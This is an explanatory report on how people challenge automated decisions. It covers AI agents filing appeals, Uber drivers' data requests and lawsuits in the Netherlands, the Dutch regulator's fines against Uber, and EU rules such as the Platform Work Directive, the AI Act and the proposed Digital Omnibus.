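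Agents could probably help people most by handling appeals. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful refusals, appeals corrected about 58 when 12 percent of the people with a usable notice appealed. If agents raised that share to 50 percent, appeals would correct 240. This would help many people who are too ill, busy or unsure of their writing to appeal by themselves.

AI agents that file appeals for patients would also file them for people with weak cases. If people appealed half of all Medicare Advantage refusals, insurers would handle about 2 million appeals a year, compared with about 470,000 in 2024. Insurers would be tempted to answer with their own software, and patients might then wait longer for a person to read their case.

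An agent's appeals also have to be good. DoNotPay, an American company, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to write legal documents for subscribers. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer, and in 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. Today's models write far better than the ones DoNotPay used, but an agent can still ruin a valid claim by missing a deadline or inventing a fact.

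Agents could reduce the advantage of people who write well or can afford a lawyer, if good agents are cheap. But the developer of an agent that is free to use may earn money from the same airlines, lenders and insurers that users want the agent to bargain with.

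## Collective complaints, regulators and courts

Even a good appeal written by an AI agent covers only one person's case, and an organisation can grant it without changing how it decides other cases. People who act together can try to change the system. Uber drivers in Europe have spent years trying to do this through data requests, complaints to regulators and lawsuits. Their largest success is a fine of almost 825 million euros, none of which goes to the drivers.

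### What a group can do that one person can't

Suppose a ride-hailing app closes a driver's account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a minute after the driver's average rating falls below 4.6. The driver suspects that no employee reviewed the case, but one closure proves little, because someone may have been on duty. If 100 drivers compare records and find that they all lost their accounts within a minute of falling below 4.6, at every hour of the day, it's hard to believe that employees reviewed the cases. The drivers have also discovered the threshold, which the company never disclosed.

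Pooled records can mislead because the drivers who volunteer their data mostly have a grievance. 100 such cases can show that software closes accounts, but not how often. Measuring how often requires the company's own records, which a regulator or court can demand.

A group can also share costs. If a lawsuit with a technical expert costs 100,000 euros, it makes no financial sense for a driver who lost 2,000 euros in income to sue alone, but 1,000 drivers could pay 100 euros each. A group can also ask for more than a single driver, who usually just wants the account back. The company can restore that account and carry on as before, much as the Australian government dropped individual Robodebt claims and kept using the same method.

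The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. The organisation can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it.

### From data requests to the appeal court

Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber in northern France from 2015 to 2019. According to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he couldn't understand why other drivers earned more than he did, so he asked Uber for all the data it held about him. He says the company refused or sent only part of it. After he organised protests in 2019, he lost his account without an explanation.

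Ben Ali then began working with Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician whose Geneva association, PersonalData.IO, helps platform workers get their data. Dehaye says it was hard even to find out where to send a request, and that Uber's replies were always incomplete. The drivers eventually learned that Uber recorded how long they waited for a ride, where they were before they accepted it and how many rides they rejected. These records don't show how Uber used the information. Ben Ali believes that drivers who rejected many rides got fewer offers. Uber says claims that it adjusts fares or rides to a driver's behaviour are "completely false".

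British drivers had similar trouble. Their union brought a case in the Netherlands in 2020, and Fortune (2020) quotes its complaint that Uber "refuses to accept any collective approach" to data requests. The union also said that Uber kept profiles of drivers with labels such as "negative attitude". Uber replied that its privacy team worked hard to answer requests. Still, each driver had to ask separately, and the union then had to combine the answers.

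Six Uber drivers asked about the systems that matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The Amsterdam District Court gave the drivers only part of what they wanted in 2021, but they did better on appeal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola in 2023 to disclose certain personal data and explain some of their automated systems.

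Four other drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The court expected Uber to prove that a real review had taken place, so the ruling is a useful precedent for people like the loan applicant who can't see what the clerk did. But the finding didn't cover the fourth driver, so even a joint case can depend on each person's facts.

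### One complaint and three fines

The French Human Rights League, a campaign group, took another route. In 2020 it complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority had to lead the case. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The complaint has led to three decisions:

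| Date of decision | Fine | What the authority objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | 10 million euros | Uber informed drivers poorly and made it hard for them to get their data |
| 22 July 2024 | 290 million euros | Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without enough protection |
| 17 August 2026 | 824,990,000 euros | Software closed drivers' accounts by itself, and Uber didn't tell them enough about this |

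The 2023 decision confirmed some of what Dehaye had said about data requests. Uber's app had a request form, but drivers couldn't easily find or read it, as Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* explains. According to PYMNTS, Uber said the authority had found only a few "low impact" problems and had dismissed most of the drivers' claims.

The Dutch authority announced the third fine on 21 August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. When the software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, it temporarily closed the driver's account. Low ratings also led to a temporary closure, and to a permanent one if they stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of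 human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were closed, which made the effect serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

Uber disputes several of these points. It told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says it ended these practices years ago. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

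The figure of 126 covers only accounts closed over ratings in one year, so it leaves out the other years and everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority hasn't published a total, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If Uber permanently closed 126 accounts over ratings in each of the five years, the fine would be about 1.3 million euros for each of those drivers, so the company's objection is understandable.

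European authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for this kind of breach, and they don't calculate the fine by counting victims. Uber's turnover was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025, so the authority could have imposed up to 1.78 billion euros, but it chose 1.85 percent of turnover. A fine based on a few hundred drivers' lost income would hardly influence a company of that size.

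### What the drivers can still claim

The earliest conduct in the case dates from 2018, eight years before the fine. A driver who lost an account that year has probably found other work by now. The fine goes to the state, so a driver who wants compensation has to claim it separately and show that the breach caused a loss.

The fine isn't final either, because Uber has appealed. Euronews (2024) reported that Uber's appeal against the 290 million euro fine suspended it until a final decision. In August 2026 Uber was still contesting both that fine and the one from 2023. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or was being challenged. The 825 million could also be reduced or annulled.

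PersonalData.IO is preparing a compensation claim, which Dehaye and Ben Ali are working on with around 19,000 drivers. Ben Ali estimates the losses at about 40,000 euros per driver, which would total 760 million euros. No court has tested this estimate.

A larger lawsuit concerns pay, so the decision on closed accounts doesn't settle it. Worker Info Exchange International, led by the former driver James Farrar, has sued Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) lists drivers in seven countries: the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. A Bulgarian news report, *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията* (24 Chasa), gives their number as about 241,000.

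Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance but now offers a price for each trip in advance. The lawsuit alleges that Uber's algorithm uses a driver's history of accepted and rejected trips to predict the lowest pay that driver would take, so two drivers could get different offers for the same trip. The organisation wants the court to declare this unlawful, order Uber to stop and award compensation. It claims that affected drivers in the UK have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Uber says its prices depend on the trip and not on the driver's behaviour.

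Drivers need to pool their data for this claim because each sees only their own offer, but pooled data may not be enough. Two drivers who get different offers for the same journey were probably in different places or received them at different times, and Uber could attribute the difference to traffic or demand. Interia's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje* reports that Uber has already objected to a University of Oxford study of drivers' pay, saying it used incomplete and selective data. An expert with access to the pricing system could price the same trip using two drivers' histories and compare the results, but only if Uber agrees or the court orders it.

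### Duties that apply without a complaint

The French drivers had to lose income before they could complain about it. Several laws require companies to prevent such problems, whether or not anyone complains.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, with no exception for consent or contracts. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. These rights also cover decisions that software only supported, so the worker doesn't have to prove that no employee was involved. The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated systems at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. If it has more than 250 workers in a country, it generally has to pay for an expert to advise those representatives, which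 removes one of the costs that drivers otherwise share.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. In late August, IO+ described the work as still under way. A directive usually binds private companies only through national law, so a driver in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce these rights against Uber. Even under national law, a platform whose employee confirms every account closure without reading the case would comply formally but provide no real human review.

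Other duties apply before a system goes into use. Under the GDPR, an organisation whose plans are likely to put people at high risk must carry out a data protection impact assessment, in which it describes what it will do with the data, judges the risks and decides how to reduce them. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

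The fictional bank would therefore have to write down who its loan model could harm, how its staff will oversee the model, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would send the result to an authority. Doing the assessment could make the bank notice before launch that applicants have no way to report a new job. But the bank assesses itself, and the law doesn't require it to show applicants the full document.

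Most suppliers of high-risk AI systems can check their own compliance, so independent audits are less common than the word "high-risk" suggests. The Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for very large online platforms, which must pay an independent auditor to examine them every year. They must also assess the risks their services create for society, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*.

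The AI Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Suppliers have to register their systems, and public authorities have to register the ones they use, although entries on policing and migration aren't public. Private deployers don't have to register the systems they use, so a loan applicant could find a credit model in the database and still not know whether their bank uses it.

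Regulators can also act early. A company in Spain was considering an AI tool to score and rank job applicants' CVs. It told the Spanish data protection authority that a person would always make the final decision and that the tool underwent periodic audits. The authority still issued a warning, as Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports. It told the company to assess the risks to applicants before using the tool and to make sure that reviewers could reach their own conclusions. The warning isn't a penalty. The authority could issue it before the tool had rejected anyone, and without being certain that the company would break the law.

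Few systems will get this much attention. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Its record fine against Uber is weak evidence of how likely a smaller company is to be penalized.

Joint investigations let authorities look at a whole industry at once. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, announced that its 2027 enforcement action will cover automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools (Privacy Track, *Automated Recruitment*). Participating authorities will examine the subject in their own countries and then compare findings. Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected applicants seldom know whether software rejected them, so few will complain. Earlier actions of this kind relied partly on questionnaires, though, and employers may describe their human reviews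 more favourably than an inspector would.

### The dispute over access requests

The drivers' cases began with requests for personal data, and the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could make such requests easier to refuse. It would let a company reject a request if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might argue that a worker wants the data only as evidence in a pay dispute.

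Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec took four cases where regulators or courts had acted against the misuse of workers' data, including those against Uber and Ola, and asked how each might have gone under the proposed rules. They concluded that workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to get information their employer already has. The institute belongs to the trade union movement, and they were predicting how courts would apply a text that isn't final. But it's easy to see how Uber could have used the proposed rule against the drivers who wanted to know how it set their pay.

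The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. Companies do have some reason to complain about access requests. A dismissed manager can demand ten years of emails mainly to make a settlement look cheaper than complying, since employees have to read every message to remove other people's data.

The GDPR already lets companies refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive, which covers the worst of these cases. A test based on purpose would let them refuse more. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could get a copy of his medical records even though he wanted to use them against his dentist. People often want their data because they suspect unlawful treatment, and a worker who checks whether software cut their pay is both protecting their data and preparing a dispute. A limit on the work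 a request can cause would address the companies' problem without anyone having to judge why the person wants the data. The EU institutions were still negotiating this part of the package in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*.

### Does the group speak for the individual?

An organisation can win something that some of the people it represents don't want. In 2021 the Dutch trade union federation FNV persuaded the Amsterdam District Court that Uber drivers were employees, and it wanted the ruling to apply to all of them. The court saw Uber's use of algorithms as a "modern relationship of authority" between the company and its drivers (Toh, 2021, *Another win for workers*).

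Six drivers took Uber's side on appeal, and in January 2026 the appeal court overturned the ruling. According to *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr, the court found that these six were self-employed because they had invested in their cars, chose their own hours and could turn down trips. It also held that courts have to decide each driver's status individually. FNV had a reasonable case for many drivers, but it couldn't speak for those six.

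This objection is much weaker against a demand that an employee check the evidence before Uber closes an account. A driver who likes being self-employed loses almost nothing from such a check and may need it one day. Whether software closed accounts on its own also depends on how the system works, so the answer is the same for most drivers.

The lawsuit over pay is harder to justify on behalf of all drivers. Worker Info Exchange says the Oxford study found that 82 percent of Uber drivers in the UK earned less per hour after Uber introduced the new pay system. If that is right, the other 18 percent earned as much as before or more. Uber says the system can raise the pay for less attractive trips, so drivers who often take those trips might lose money if the court ended it.

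Outside funding can also give an organisation different interests from its members. Innsworth, a company that finances lawsuits, is paying for the pay claim, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*. Funders normally take a share of what a case wins. Their money lets drivers bring claims they couldn't otherwise afford, but an investor may prefer a quick cash settlement to a long fight over how the algorithm works. Worker Info Exchange describes itself as a non-profit and "not a claims firm" on its sign-up page for drivers, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*.

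Dutch law offers some protection against these conflicts. The court checks whether an organisation is representative enough to bring a collective claim, and it must approve any settlement. Drivers who live in the Netherlands can opt out, while those abroad generally have to opt in. A driver who stays out can still sue alone for compensation. But nobody can opt out of a change to the algorithm, because Uber would be very unlikely to keep the old pay system for the few drivers who preferred it.
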